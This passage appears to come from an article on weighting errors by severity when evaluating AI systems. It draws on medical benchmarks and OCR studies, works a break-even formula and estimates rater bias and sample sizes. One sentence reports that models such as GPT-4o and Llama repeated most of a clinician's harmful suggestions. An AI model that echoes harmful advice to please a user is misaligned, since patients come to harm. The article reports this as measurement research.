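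Weighting errors by severity is more likely to change how systems rank when they make different kinds of error. In *IatroBench* (2026), Claude Opus did more harm than GPT-5.2 through what it said (average scores of 0.16 and 0.09) but less through what it left out (0.79 and 1.13), so their ranking by harm depends on how much omissions count. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeated a clinician's harmful suggestions. GPT-4o repeated slightly fewer of the mildly harmful ones than Llama 3.3 70B (90% against 92%) but more of the severely harmful ones (90% against 82%).

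*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) starts with a ranking of models by preference rather than accuracy. Adjusting the ranking for clinical safety ratings moved several cautious models up and some persuasive ones down, although differences in the tasks may explain part of the change.

Severity ratings may be more useful for finding errors than for ranking systems. In *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, Nguyen and Zang (2026) studied software that turns images of text into characters. They had a model rate how hard each wrong character would be for a reader to notice and repair. Readers can easily repair "strategicallv", but not an agency's initials changed from AGFD to ACFD. The tenth of errors that the model rated worst contained 81% to 92% of the damage in the tenth that readers rated worst.

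The researchers also picked pairs of transcriptions that the weighted and plain error rates ranked in opposite order. Readers agreed with the weighted rate's ranking on 71% of the English pairs and 78% of the Chinese pairs. But for scoring whole transcriptions, an unweighted rate that ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation matched readers' ratings at least as well.

### How much disagreement a decision can bear

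Two people can disagree widely about severity and still choose the same system, as with the advice line's break-even weight of 9. When one system makes more errors overall and the other makes more severe ones,

break-even weight = 1 + (difference in all errors)/(difference in severe errors)

Per 1,000 questions, Gemma makes about 6 fewer errors in total than Mistral, but 35 more of its errors are severe. The two models break even when a severe error counts 1 + 6/35 ≈ 1.2 times as much as any other error, so Mistral is the better choice for anyone who gives severe errors more weight than that.

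The result is less lopsided on the study's smaller set of 4,000 questions, where the error rates were 38.7% for Gemma and 56.6% for Mistral and the break-even weight is 1 + 179/59 ≈ 4. If the judges labelled five times as many errors severe as they should have for both models, the difference in severe errors would be a fifth as large and the break-even weight would rise to about 16. Someone who considers an invented court ruling as bad as 50 wrong dates would still choose Mistral.

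A judge that is harsher on one system than another causes more trouble. In *ERRORQUAKE*, the share of "moderate error" verdicts that were too harsh ranged from 15% for some models to 55% for others. If the same were true of severe errors, two systems judged to have made 100 each might really have made 85 and 45. Uneven judging could then explain most of a twofold difference between systems, while a ninefold difference would shrink to about fivefold at worst.

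The same raters should score both systems without knowing which is which. If a rater is equally strict with both, the systems' ranking will usually stay the same. Judging a system against a fixed limit is harder, because whether it has fewer than one severe failure in 10,000 cases depends on what the rater counts as severe. Even consistent ratings won't settle which system to choose if two doctors give severity weights on opposite sides of the break-even weight, at which the two systems come out equal.

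### What would settle the question

Medicine already has shared scales for rating the severity of harm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) lists two for harm that has occurred, from the World Health Organization and a US health care research agency, and one by Dean and Barber for the potential harm of medication errors. Studies would be easier to compare if they used the same scale, but raters who agree with one another can still be wrong about which errors hurt people.

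Researchers could check the ratings against actual harm by collecting errors that reached patients and having clinicians rate them without knowing what happened next. Suppose 1,000 errors rated moderate led to 10 lasting injuries, and 1,000 rated severe led to 50. Severe errors would be five times as harmful by this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 10. That interval includes the ratio of 3 between severe and moderate harm in *First, do NOHARM*, but not a ratio of 2. The researchers would also have to record which errors staff corrected in time, or a dangerous kind of error that pharmacists usually catch would look harmless.

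Researchers could test whether severity changes rankings by giving several systems the same cases and having the same clinicians rate every error. They would have to fix the severity classes in advance and use enough cases. Allaf and Ozcan estimate that about 130 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in serious errors. For rarer failures, researchers would need far more. Distinguishing one severe failure in 1,000 from two in 1,000 with the same 80% chance would take about 23,500 cases for each system, and *First, do NOHARM* has 1,100.
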